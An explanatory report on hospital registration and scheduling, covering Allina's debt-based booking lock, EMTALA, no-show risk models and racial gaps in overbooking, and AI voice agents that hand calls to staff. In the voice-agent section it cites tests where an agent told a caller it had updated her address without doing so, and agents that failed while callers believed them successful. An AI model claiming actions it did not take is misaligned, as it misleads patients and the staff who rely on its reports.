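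Few outsiders could have found the mistake. Doctors saw notices in patients' charts, but Allina left the policy out of its public answers about billing. When a couple Allina was suing asked for a copy, Allina's lawyers replied that it had no written policy on canceling appointments over debt. Allina called the cutoffs rare but would not give a number, so the share of excluded patients who qualified for free care is unknown.

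Allina had suspended the policy from March 2020 to April 2021 because of the pandemic. It paused the policy again on June 9, 2023, eight days after the newspaper's report, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison announces new steps in renewed focus on medical billing* (2023), which also announced an investigation. That August, Allina Health (2023) said it would "formally transition away" from the policy. The announcement came a few hours before the attorney general's public hearing on medical billing, according to MPR News' *Allina halts policy denying non-emergency care to debtors*.

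Minnesota has since made the practice illegal. Minnesota Statutes' *Denial of Health Treatment or Services Due to Outstanding Medical Debt* (2024) bars providers from refusing medically necessary care because a patient or someone in her household owes them money. Providers may require a payment plan, but it must consider what the patient says she can afford.

Other hospitals have had similar policies. The Lown Institute's *This hospital system denied care to patients with medical debt* summarizes a 2022 KFF Health News investigation of 528 hospitals. Of these, 55 had policies that allowed them to deny non-emergency care over debt, and another 22 said they allowed it but did not currently do it, for a total of about 15 percent. The New York Times reports about 20 percent and also credits KFF Health News.

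### Identity, race and language

Registrars rarely lock anyone out, but what they enter determines what other staff and programs do later. They have to start by finding the right chart. Many health systems use software that scores how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. In the widely used Fellegi-Sunter method, each field that agrees adds

**log₂(m/u)**

to the score, where m is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to one person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to two different people. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

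The EHR in the knee case has a record with the patient's name but a different address. Suppose that birth dates agree in 95 percent of true matches and 0.01 percent of false ones. A matching birth date adds about 13 points to the match score. If addresses agree in 70 percent of true matches and 0.1 percent of false ones, the different address subtracts less than 2. The record is probably hers, because addresses change far more often than recorded birth dates do. But a hospital still has to choose the default score at which the software links records automatically.

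Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, tested this method on four sets of record pairs from Indiana, 62,000 pairs in all. It found between 70 and 97 percent of the true matches, depending on the age group and the data source, and tended to do worse for groups with more missing or conflicting data. Two human reviewers disagreed on 3.9 percent of the pairs, even with full reference data. A registrar in a hurry can create a new chart faster than he can work out which existing one is right. Barboi and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 5 to 10 percent of hospital records are duplicates and that human error at registration causes up to 92 percent of these.

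A required question about race can still produce unreliable answers. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan to describe their child's race, using the same options as the child's health system. The chart matched the parent's answer exactly for only 41 to 78 percent of children, depending on the system. Combining the options into five or six broad groups raised the match to between 79 and 88 percent. In one system that offered a Middle Eastern or North African category, parents chose it for 51 children, but the charts listed 33 of them as white.

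All three health systems had a process for recording race at registration and checking it at later visits, but none had verified how regularly staff followed it. Freed and colleagues suggest that some staff feel uncomfortable asking and enter their best guess instead. The software accepts a completed field whether or not anyone asked the patient. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a study at an academic medical center, found that race was recorded incorrectly for 13 percent of patients and suggests that some clerks did not know they could select more than one race.

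An error in the language field can affect a patient's care the same day. In an audit of 323 patients at three Toronto hospitals, *Accuracy of preferred language data in a multi-hospital electronic health record* found that the recorded language was right for 86 percent of patients, but for only 69 percent of those who preferred a language other than English. A default of "English" would produce this pattern, as would staff assuming that patients speak English, and the percentages alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

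Even a correct entry may have no effect if clinical staff cannot see it. *Language assistance for limited English proficiency patients in a public ED* describes an emergency department where registration staff recorded patients' requests for an interpreter, but doctors and nurses could not see those requests in a new EHR. The hospital later added an icon to the board that emergency staff use to track patients.

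### Coverage checks by software and agents

The coverage field determines who gets the bill and often how large it is. Under a policy revised in June 2024, Allina Health (2024) expects staff to look for every possible payer at registration and try to identify patients who may qualify for free care. Software searches unpaid accounts at least monthly for insurance that staff missed. With these and some other checks in place, a director can certify that accounts are ready for a collection agency without anyone reviewing each one. Staff in the main billing department must review each debt above $25,000 and, every quarter, check a sample of at least 25 accounts that have already gone to collection. A $20,000 debt could therefore reach an agency without anyone having read the account. The monthly search may still catch many mistakes that a registrar would not have time to look for.

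A wrong coverage rule can last for years. *Attorney General Ellison secures up to $1.4M in medical-debt reduction and refunds* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, describes a settlement over allegations that Stevens Community Medical Center miscalculated the discount for uninsured patients with household incomes below $125,000 and so billed some of them up to 20.5 percent more than state law allows. The settlement covers care from April 2020 to December 2025 and requires the hospital to notify 3,478 patients. By default, these patients receive no refund or debt reduction, and they must verify their income to get either.

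An AI agent that verifies coverage could log in to the payer's website before every visit and notice that a plan has lapsed. This would help patients whose registrar would otherwise have relied on last year's card. But in the knee case, the agent might correctly confirm that her employer's plan is active and still send the bill to the wrong insurer, because she fell at work. It would have to ask her whether the injury happened at work, or leave that question to a registrar. An agent that registers patients also has to match them to existing charts, and if it treats every uncertain match as a new patient, it will create duplicate charts faster than a registrar could.

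Hospitals should test agents on cases where the coverage is active but belongs to the wrong payer, and on cases where a search finds no insurance for a patient who has some. A high rate of completed registrations would not reveal either mistake. The record should also distinguish "the patient said no" from "the agent found nothing".

### Asking for money before care

Registrars often ask patients to pay before seeing a doctor. In the knee case, the registrar might ask for part of the patient's deductible. He could also tell her about financial help, and his script may determine which she hears first.

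Washington State sued Providence, a large nonprofit hospital system, in 2022 over how its staff collected payment from patients. According to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Resolution benefits nearly 100,000 Washingtonians*, staff training included the lines "Ask every patient every time" and "Don't accept the first no". The Herald, a newspaper in Everett, Washington, reported the state's allegation that after a patient first refused to pay, staff had to try to collect at least three more times before mentioning charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for people with low incomes. A registrar could physically have mentioned it sooner, but that would have gone against the training.

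Providence (2022) called the charges inaccurate and unfair, and said it had provided $79 million in free and discounted care in Washington in 2020. It later settled, and Healthcare Dive reports that Providence agreed to refund about $20 million to more than 30,000 patients and forgive $137 million owed by more than 65,000 others.

Providence also had a tool from Experian, a credit-reporting company, that identified patients who might qualify for charity care. Such tools estimate a patient's ability to pay, often from credit and household data. The Herald's *Lawsuit Everett hospital hid charity care in the fine print* reports the state's allegation that hospitals knowingly pursued these patients for payment anyway, and wrote off their bills as charity care only after extensive attempts to collect had failed. If this is true, the software had identified many of the right patients, and the hospitals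 caused the harm by trying to collect from them.

Like the no-show scores that some clinics use in scheduling, a score that predicts whether patients will pay could be used in opposite ways. A hospital could use it to offer free care at the front desk or to demand a deposit from people who look unlikely to pay. A registrar who sees only "request $400" cannot tell whether the software rated the patient as rich or nobody has looked at her income. He could help her more if the screen showed that she might qualify for charity care and let him drop the request.

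### What EMTALA allows at the emergency desk

Federal law restricts what a hospital can do about payment in its emergency department. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) applies to hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, but it protects every patient who comes to their emergency departments. The regulation, eCFR's *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases*, requires a medical screening examination to find out whether the patient has an emergency condition. If she does, the hospital must stabilize her or arrange an appropriate transfer.

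The hospital may not delay examination or treatment to ask about insurance or payment. It also may not seek an insurer's authorization until it has examined the patient and started any treatment needed to stabilize her. Registrars may still ask whether she has insurance and what it is, as long as asking does not delay her care or unduly discourage her from staying.

The timing of a question therefore matters more than its content. A registrar can ask for an insurance card while the patient waits for a busy nurse, but he can't keep her at the desk once the nurse is ready. In *Efficient registrars can trigger EMTALA violation*, the lawyer Stephen Frew says the good-faith violation he sees most often involves an "efficient employee" who is trying to save the patient time. Relias Media's *Safest course on copays* warns that asking for a copay, the patient's fixed share of the cost, before the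 examination could drive her away.

The government can end a hospital's Medicare agreement over EMTALA violations, and hospitals may not punish employees who report them. But EMTALA does not cover ordinary clinic appointments, so Allina could keep its emergency rooms open to everyone and still lock the same patients out of its clinics. The law also would not help the knee patient if the imaging center refused to scan her until she paid.

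### When a lock is the better choice

EMTALA also supports some locks. An emergency department could lock the payment screen until a clinician records that the examination is complete and any stabilizing treatment has begun. The registrar would lose little useful discretion, since the law already forbids him to delay care for payment. He could also tell a manager who wanted him to collect sooner that the screen was locked. *Emergency Department Registration Processing* (2026), one hospital's written policy, prohibits staff from using prior authorizations before the examination is complete, but a busy registrar can overlook a written policy more easily than a locked screen.

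Suppose software blocks registrars from merging 1,000 pairs of charts because the birth dates differ, but in 50 of those pairs both charts belong to the same patient. Without the lock, registrars might correctly merge 45 of the 50, saving one point of trouble each time. If they also wrongly merged 5 of the other 950 pairs, and each mistake did 100 points of harm by putting one patient's allergies in another's chart, the harm would be 500 points against a gain of 45. The lock is clearly better, especially if a records specialist can still merge the 45 pairs later.

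Clinical software has locks for similar reasons. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, describes hard stops that prevent a clinician from placing a potentially dangerous order. Some let the clinician continue after consulting a pharmacist or another specialist. The review also cites a 22 percent drop in prescription errors associated with drug alerts. That figure supports the use of warnings, but it is only indirect evidence for locks because clinicians can ignore many alerts.

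Allina's lock fails the same comparison. If Gragert had wrongly booked a patient who could pay but wouldn't, the clinic might have lost the price of a visit, though Allina could have recovered some of that later. But the lock also kept her from booking anyone who qualified for free care, even if that patient needed to see a doctor about a chronic illness. Allina could have asked schedulers to refer doubtful cases to a financial counselor instead of blocking every booking.

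## Risk scores and overbooking in scheduling

A no-show model estimates how likely a patient is to miss an appointment without telling the clinic in time. If the scheduler in the knee case works at a hospital that uses one, he may see a percentage or a label such as "high risk" next to the patient's name. The hospital can use these scores for reminder calls or for double-booking, giving two patients the same slot in the hope that one won't come.

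*Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) gives an average no-show rate of about 23 percent across four decades of studies worldwide. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) health system loses about a quarter of a million appointment slots a year, according to the trade publication HealthLeaders.

### How a no-show model is built

A no-show model learns from past appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) built one for two MRI machines at the University Hospital of Zurich. They counted a patient as a no-show if she gave less than two days' notice, because staff struggle to refill a slot that late. They gave the software 38,141 appointments from 2015 to 2021, with 14 facts about each, including the hour, the patient's age and marital status, her distance from the hospital, how far ahead she had booked and how often she had missed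 appointments before. The software searched 80 percent of the data for patterns associated with missed appointments, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

A common measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who misses an appointment than to a random patient who comes. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Zurich model scored 0.65 in testing and 0.61 on new appointments over the next 13 months. In testing, nearly four of the ten patients it ranked highest each week missed their scans, compared with fewer than two of ten picked at random.

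The model got worse partly because the hospital's records changed. Its most useful predictor had been a blank "reason for appointment" field. That field was blank for about 13 to 15 percent of appointments in most of the training years, but for only 5 to 6 percent by 2023. The model may therefore have learned how staff filled in the form as well as how patients behaved.

No-show models can perform far worse in ordinary use than in research. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* reports an AUC of 0.90 for a model with 46 inputs, against 0.64 for the patient's past no-show rate alone. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Epic's model, which more than 142 organizations use, on 92,457 patients at community clinics in north Texas. Its AUC was 0.58, and its scores were too high for high-risk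 patients and too low for low-risk ones.

### What the scheduler sees

At one large US health system that Flagel describes, the software scored every appointment at booking and again each night in the week before it. The scores appeared on the scheduling screens, and each department decided what to do about them. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) describe an English hospital trust where clerks saw a list of patients sorted into low, medium and high risk of non-attendance. The trust chose the cut-offs partly to get a suitable number of patients into the high-risk group, so a patient's label depended on more than their own risk.

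When a patient is labeled "high risk" for a no-show, the clinic may be responsible for some of that risk. *Nudging New York*, a study of 11 community health facilities, found that the strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient had an assigned provider, followed by how long she had to wait for the appointment. A scheduler who sees only the label can't tell whether the patient is unreliable or the clinic gave her a date three months away.

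### How a score becomes a double-booked slot

Predictive overbooking software uses the scores to search for the schedule with the lowest total of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. Each of the three is weighted separately.

Suppose ten patients need to see a doctor who has eight half-hour slots, so two of the slots must take two patients each. Four patients have a 40 percent risk of not coming, and six have a 20 percent risk. If one patient's absence tells us nothing about another's, the chance that both patients in a shared slot arrive is

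**(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)**

where p₁ and p₂ are their no-show risks. For two high-risk patients, this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. For two low-risk patients, it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

If the four high-risk patients share the two double-booked slots, two patients arrive for the same slot an average of 0.72 times a morning. If four low-risk patients share them, this happens 1.28 times. The first schedule also leaves the doctor with fewer empty slots, about 1.5 instead of 2.1, because the patients most likely to miss appointments don't have slots to themselves. The efficient choice is therefore to double-book the high-risk patients, but then all the extra waiting falls on those of them who keep their appointments. A high-risk patient who turns up has a 30 percent chance of having to wait while the doctor sees someone else, and a low-risk patient has none, if we ignore delays that spill into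 later slots.

In real schedules, overbooking one slot can delay patients in the next. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with five patients and four slots. The software books the two patients most likely to miss their appointments into the same slot. The next most likely goes in the slot right after it and waits if both of the others arrive, while the first patient of the morning never waits.

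Poor predictions weaken the argument for double-booking high-risk patients. A rough calculation from Agovi's figures suggests that patients in the Texas clinics with a predicted no-show risk of 40 percent had a real risk of about 30 percent, while a prediction of 20 percent was nearly right. Two high-risk patients booked into the same slot would both arrive about half the time, compared with about 61 percent for two low-risk patients. The clinic would gain much less from double-booking high-risk patients than the scores implied, and those patients would still do all the extra waiting.

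A clinic can also use the scores without choosing which patients share a slot. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* suggests adding one slot to a session when the expected number of no-shows passes a set threshold. The expected number in the example above is 2.8. Researchers are still working on automated methods, as in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

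### The racial gap in waiting times

The ten-patient example does not include race, but no-show rates often differ between racial groups. *No-Show Rates in a Cardiology Clinic During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that Black patients at one safety-net hospital missed 33 percent of visits and white patients missed 24 percent. Rates also varied by insurance, from 16 percent with one private insurer to 37 percent in one Medicaid plan. Patients with less money are more likely to have trouble getting a ride, childcare or time off work.

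In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied predictive overbooking using simulated data and data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients had a higher no-show risk than its other patients. With the standard scheduling method, Black patients in the clinic's data waited about 30 percent longer than other patients.

Their solution keeps the predictions and changes the software's goal. The standard method minimizes the waiting time of all patients together. The "race-aware" method minimizes the waiting time of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues compare it with three alternatives:

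| Method | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | About 30% | None |
| Assume the same no-show risk for everyone | None | 14% |
| Leave zip code, marital status, employment and similar facts out of the predictions | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimize waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant gap | 1% |

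Leaving out zip codes does not close the gap, because a patient's history of missed visits also correlates with race. The race-aware method probably loses so little efficiency because a busy clinic has many almost equally efficient schedules, and the software can pick one that spreads waiting more evenly.

These percentages come from experiments with scheduling methods, not from timing patients in waiting rooms. The publisher, INFORMS, obscures this in its press release, *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), by saying that Black patients can face 30 percent longer waits at doctors' offices and other facilities. The gap at another clinic would depend on how much it overbooks and how much its patients' risks differ.

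In a summary of the study, Samorani suggests that the bad experience of a long wait could make patients less engaged and so lead to more no-shows. Since past no-shows raise the risk score, the software might then double-book the same patients more often. This is plausible, but much harder to test than the difference in waiting times.

Clinics may face legal risk whether or not they use race in scheduling. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) reports an argument by professors Sharona Hoffman and Andy Podgurski that unintentional discrimination by healthcare AI may violate federal civil rights law. A clinic that adopts the race-aware method has to use race openly when it assigns slots. Shanklin and colleagues (2022) thought this was unlikely to be prohibited for scheduling, though they described the law on AI as unsettled.

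A model can also underestimate a group's no-shows. In the Texas clinics, Epic's model predicted about 14 percent fewer no-shows among Black patients than occurred. If a clinic used those scores to overbook, the error would spare some Black patients a shared slot, but if it used them to decide whom to call, some of the same patients would not get a reminder. To determine whom a model's errors harm, an auditor needs to know how the clinic uses the scores as well as how accurate they are.

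### Reminders and rides instead of double-booking

UCSF considered overbooking with Epic's model, whose inputs included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and financial class. According to HealthLeaders, its staff built a version without these inputs that worked about equally well. They still decided against using it for booking, and used it instead for reminders, outreach and rides to the clinic. In a pilot in 12 departments, no-shows fell by an average of 9 percent. The comparison was with the previous year, so some of the fall may have had other causes. UCSF's Sara Murray says Epic has since improved its model.

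Randomized trials give better evidence, some of it encouraging. Flagel describes one by Tarabichi and colleagues at a US safety-net system, where schedulers phoned patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15 percent. The no-show rate was 33 percent with the calls and 36 percent without them. Among Black patients it was 36 percent with the calls and 42 percent without, so the calls narrowed the racial gap. A review that Flagel cites found that calls to patients chosen by a model reduced no-shows by a median of 39 percent across three trials. In the one trial of patient navigators, staff who help people get to their care, the reduction was 45 percent. The review found very little certainty that overbooking had any effect.

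Other attempts to reduce missed appointments failed. McMahon and colleagues randomly assigned high-risk MRI patients in Zurich to a phone reminder or no call, and about 22 percent of each group missed their scans. Only 158 of the 274 patients answered the phone. Those who answered were less likely to miss their scans, but people who answer calls from a hospital may be more likely to keep appointments anyway.

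At the English trust, no-shows fell significantly in three of nine outpatient services, but all three also had other efforts under way. Clerks were supposed to use a script to ask patients whether they needed an interpreter or transport. Most ignored it, and some calls took only 20 seconds. When one patient did ask for transport, the clerk had to check with a manager, who said the patient must arrange it herself or call back to change the appointment. A risk score won't help patients who need transport if the clerks who see it can't arrange a ride.

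It is also unclear how much the score adds. According to Flagel, no study has directly compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everyone. Text messages cost almost nothing to send, so a clinic may have little reason to limit them to high-risk patients. Calls and rides take more time and money, so a score is more likely to be useful for deciding who gets them.

### What a scheduler knows that the score does not

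Suppose a patient with kidney failure missed three Tuesday appointments because she had dialysis on Tuesdays. Her dialysis center has now moved her to Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The scheduler hears this on the phone and knows that Tuesdays now suit her, but the model rates her as high risk because of the three missed visits. A second patient has never missed a visit, so the model gives him a low risk score for a Friday appointment. The model has no record that he has just started dialysis on Fridays. The scheduler can use the reason behind each possible absence to give the first patient a slot of her own and offer the second another day.

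Software has trouble inferring such reasons from records. Rajabzadeh (2025) used 1.8 million chemotherapy appointments at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to predict missed visits and then to infer why patients missed them. On the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, the model for predicting missed visits scored 0.82, but the models for inferring the reasons scored only 0.57 and 0.54.

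Sometimes a missed appointment is the hospital's mistake. Patients at the English trust often told clerks that they had tried to cancel by phone or email but nobody had acted on it. If the hospital then recorded a no-show, the patient's next risk score would probably go up.

A scheduler can have information that the score doesn't include, but no published study seems to have tested whether schedulers are right more often than the score when they override it. Epic's AUC of 0.58 leaves a lot of room for improvement, but overrides would help only if the right ones outweighed the wrong ones. Some schedulers may also trust the score too much to question it, a tendency known as automation bias.

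The closest evidence is discouraging. Laverty and colleagues watched clerks at the English trust choose whom to call from the risk list. Some openly avoided patients who didn't speak English as a first language, and one said they assumed someone else would phone those patients. All three observers thought other clerks were quietly skipping people, for instance those whose names were "not obviously British". The clerks had little training in booking interpreters, which may explain much of this, but the patients they skipped were among those most likely to need the help.

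A clinic could test overrides by randomizing them. Each time a scheduler disagreed with the score, a random draw would decide whose choice the clinic followed, and the clinic could later compare waiting times and empty slots between the two sets of cases. Checking only whether the scheduler's predictions came true would be misleading. If he expects a patient to miss her visit and finds her a ride, she may come because of the ride, and his prediction will look wrong. The clinic would also have to compare results by race and language, since a good average can hide unequal treatment.

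## Handing a call from an AI agent to a person

At some hospitals and clinics, a voice agent now answers calls before staff do. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, use "voice agent" to mean a program, built on a large language model, that holds a spoken conversation in real time. Schedulers can override a risk score only if they take the call, so an agent that is meant to leave exceptions to staff must identify them before it ends the call.

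### A call, step by step

Suppose the knee patient phones to book her MRI and an agent answers. To establish who she is, it first asks for her name, date of birth and perhaps phone number. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems on simulated calls to services that included a bank, an insurer and a healthcare phone line. The systems misheard about one in six of the details that callers gave to prove their identity, and the most accurate system misheard about one in ten.

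If the caller's details don't match, the agent can ask her to spell her name, ask for another detail or transfer her. It should not tell her which detail was wrong, because an impostor could use that to guess again. In *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated calls about bank cards, agents made this mistake even when they correctly refused to act for an unverified caller.

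The agent then asks why she is calling. She says she needs an MRI for her knee, and the agent finds the order, which is marked "routine". She might mention right away that she can't manage the stairs at work, or two minutes later when the agent offers a date three weeks away, or only if someone asks how her knee is.

Maggie Gentry of Community Health Network, a US health system, calls booking "a gated process" in TechTarget's *Are AI agents the key to optimizing online appointment scheduling?*, because doctors, specialties and referral requirements all restrict who can book what. Some of these restrictions protect patients. To book online at the network's urgent care centers, patients have to tick a box confirming that their symptoms are not an emergency, and those who missed the box used to get stuck. The network's agent now shows them how to go back and tick it. This helps patients who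 overlooked the box, but a patient who left it blank because she wasn't sure whether her symptoms were an emergency needs to be asked about them.

Finally, the agent books the scan or hands the call to a person. If it books, the scheduler may never hear about the stairs.

An AI agent has to classify a call while it is still going on, and even people who have the whole call in front of them can struggle to do that. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026), reviewers used recordings and transcripts to sort 837 calls to an agent at a Florida clinic. They classed 12 calls as clinical or urgent and 70, about one in twelve, as "other/unclear", a category that included wrong numbers as well as ambiguous requests.

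### Four triggers for a handoff

Designers mostly rely on four kinds of trigger, and each misses a different group of patients.

| Trigger | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's request | She asks for a person | Patients who don't know that anything is wrong, or that they can ask |
| Keyword | Software checks her words against a list, such as "chest pain" | Danger described in ordinary words, such as "my leg's gone a funny color" |
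| Low confidence | The program estimates how likely it is to have understood her, and transfers the call below a set level | Calls in which it got the words right but missed what they implied |
| Failed step | The identity check fails, or no open slot fits the rules | A booking that goes through but is wrong for this patient |

The knee patient's call might not meet any of the four conditions for a handoff. She doesn't ask for a person or use alarming words, she speaks clearly, and there is an open slot in three weeks.

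A trigger that hands over a call when a step fails also depends on the agent attempting the step. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on simulated customer-service calls. In one call, an agent told the customer it had updated her shipping address but had not sent any instruction to the database. No step had failed, so this kind of trigger would not have handed the call to a person.

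Some systems also transfer callers who sound frustrated. This may help a patient whom the agent has repeatedly misunderstood, but it favors people who show their annoyance over people who play down their symptoms. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on calls about electricity bills. The agents transferred 7.6 percent of angry callers and 4.1 percent of calm ones, although none of the calls required a transfer. The angry and calm callers had different requests, so anger may not explain the whole gap.

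### What a containment rate counts

Call centers often judge a voice agent by its containment rate, the share of calls it closes without help from staff. Suppose a clinic's agent answers 1,000 calls, including 30 exceptions, and recognizes 24 of the exceptions, or 80 percent. It hands those 24 to staff but may close the other 6 itself. If it does, those 6 count as contained, just as correctly booked checkups do.

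If the agent also hands over 97 of the 970 routine calls unnecessarily, staff take 121 calls in all and the containment rate is 87.9 percent. If an update caused the agent to recognize only half of the exceptions, the agent would close the other 15 and the containment rate would rise to 88.8 percent.

The clinic could instead make the agent more cautious. If it then recognized 27 of the 30 exceptions but handed over 291 routine calls, the containment rate would fall to 68.2 percent. Staff would take 197 more calls, three of them exceptions. The change would be worthwhile if those three patients had blood clots, but probably not if the agent would only have booked them for 15 minutes instead of 30.

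Spot checks may not find the 6 missed exceptions. A manager who listened to 50 random calls out of the 879 that the first agent closed would have about a 70 percent chance of hearing none of them. She would probably find more by looking for patients who called again or went to an emergency department within a few days.

Catholic Health, a hospital system on Long Island, set a containment goal of 30 percent for its first voice agent. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the agent reached 54 percent on its first day and later 64 percent. The figures come from Allyson Collins, a Catholic Health vice president, who presented them alongside an executive from Notable, the agent's vendor. But this agent worked on the patient portal help desk, where it reset passwords and recovered usernames. If it fails, the patient still can't log in, so she knows at once and can call back.

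Collins also reported savings of $60,000 in two months. The help desk had been getting about 5,000 calls a month at $10 each, so the reported savings equal roughly $10 for every contained call. If Catholic Health calculated the savings this way, they include calls that the agent closed wrongly and leave out the price of the software.

Catholic Health has since begun using voice agents on its patient-access lines, which get about 600,000 calls a year. The agents are starting with identity checks, triage and routing. If an agent handled all of these calls with the hypothetical error rates above, it would wrongly close 3,600 exceptions a year. The 64 percent from the help desk is therefore a poor guide to how safe the agent would be on these lines.

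### Agents at work in clinics

The Florida neurology practice gives the most detailed account of an agent that takes every call. Before March 2026, its staff often had more than 500 unanswered messages, and a patient with a new seizure could wait in the same queue as someone asking for directions. With the agent, the backlog fell below 10. The agent passed calls to staff if they involved suspected emergencies, medication problems, complicated scheduling conflicts or insurance appeals, or if the caller asked for a person. It was not connected to the EHR, so staff still entered appointments themselves.

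Espinosa and colleagues, who work at the practice they studied, identified no missed emergencies but did not formally measure safety. They also report that the agent answered 400 to 500 calls a day but logged only about 64 "encounters" a day, and these figures are hard to reconcile. An agent that misses some emergencies may still be safer than a phone that nobody answers, but it would compare much less favorably with a well-staffed reception desk.

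The practice's reviewers estimated that 35 to 50 percent of calls would need a person even if the agent could use the clinic's other software. This roughly matches an Amazon executive's statement that the company's health-system customers report up to 60 percent of patient calls are routine, which would leave at least 40 percent that are not.

Astrana Health, a California-based medical group, divides the work similarly. Its agents handle scheduling, rescheduling and general questions, and people take over when a request is too complex or the patient asks for a person, according to TechTarget's *AI fills front office staffing gaps, but who manages the AI?*. Third Way Health, which Astrana partly owns, supplies both the agents and the human teams. Its chief executive, Frederik Mueller, said people are needed to persuade an unsure patient to come for a checkup or to handle an exception to a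 payment policy.

Mueller also described tasks that an agent and a person share. For example, the agent books an appointment for the next day, and a team member then tells the doctor through the doctor's preferred channel. Other staff confirm that the agent actually made its bookings, review calls that went badly, and test the agent when a clinic changes its procedures. A containment rate can leave out all of this work because it happens outside the call.

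Astrana reported about 40 percent more visits per provider per day after it brought in Third Way. It had also improved its own processes, so the agents' share of that gain is unknown.

An AI agent can hand a call to a person only if someone is available to take it. In a survey of 200 executives at US medical practices, 59 percent said that the continuing need for human backup was a challenge with front-office AI, and only 7 percent said their practices were fully staffed and stable. Third Way, which commissioned the survey, sells human backup and so benefits from the first finding. But if the second figure is even roughly right, many clinics would be transferring patients to the same understaffed desks that led them to buy an agent.

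Amazon expanded Amazon Connect Health on November 17, 2026, so that its AI agents can handle a whole incoming call, including several requests in a row, such as an appointment, a refill and a question about parking. Kayser (2026) reports in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* that the agents transfer calls that involve urgent concerns, frustration or a request for a person. Amazon reported that at UC San Diego Health, the average call had shortened by about a minute, from four minutes, 30 percent fewer callers hung up before getting through, and staff were freed from about 630 hours a week of checking patients' identities. Temple Health in Philadelphia reported using the agents for identity checks on thousands of calls a week. Because these results come from identity checks, they give little evidence of how well the new agents recognize calls that should go to a person.

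Amazon's agent can pass the information it gathers through a link with Epic to the person who takes over the call, so the patient doesn't have to repeat her date of birth. However, if she mentions stairs and the agent records only "wants knee MRI, routine order", the scheduler may finish the booking without asking anything else. It would be more useful for him to have her own words, including the remark about the stairs.

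### Accents, background noise and hidden urgency

Tests by outside researchers are less encouraging than the figures from vendors and their customers. Ray and colleagues tested voice systems from OpenAI, Google and xAI on tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Most of these researchers work at Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. The systems completed 31 to 51 percent of the tasks with clear American speech, and 26 to 38 percent with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. A leading text model completed 85 percent of the same tasks in writing.

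On the shop's tasks, accents alone lowered the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points. The xAI system's rate fell from 48 to 30 percent, while Google's fell only from 45 to 44. The most common obstacle was the identity check, where agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. The researchers used synthetic voices, and newer models have come out, so these numbers may not hold for today's products. But the difference between the two systems suggests that a hospital should test any system it is considering with its own patients' accents.

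If a failed identity check transfers the call to a person, patients whose speech the software recognizes poorly will reach one more often, which may help them. If it ends the call, those patients lose access.

Background speech can disrupt a voice agent more than an accent does. Meyer and colleagues at Veris AI, a company that runs simulations for testing agents, tested 14 voice systems on deliberately difficult calls about electricity bills. The systems completed 38.7 percent of calls in a quiet room and 8.6 percent with a television on. Some responded to speech from the television. A patient who is ill at home may well have a television on during a call.

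The simulated callers were also poor judges of the result. They believed they had got what they wanted in 2,072 calls, but the agent had failed in 54.2 percent of these, often because it had not made the required change. A patient could likewise hang up satisfied and arrive for an appointment that doesn't exist. Her call would count as a success in both the clinic's containment rate and its satisfaction survey.

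Most of this research is about English speakers. *VoiceAgentBench* is an exception. It contains more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests and covers Hindi, Bengali and four other Indian languages. Athenahealth, which sells software to medical practices, announced a multilingual phone assistant for the second half of 2026, according to TechTarget's *Athenahealth expands AI-driven patient engagement capabilities*. The announcement did not include error rates by language.

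These phone tests also provide little evidence about whether agents recognize exceptions. Bhosale and colleagues did not let agents transfer calls. Their tests included a healthcare line, and their best system completed 49 percent of tasks across all settings. Meyer and colleagues allowed transfers but excluded calls that needed a transfer. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that checking whether a system identifies the cases that need a person is particularly important for AI that talks to patients.

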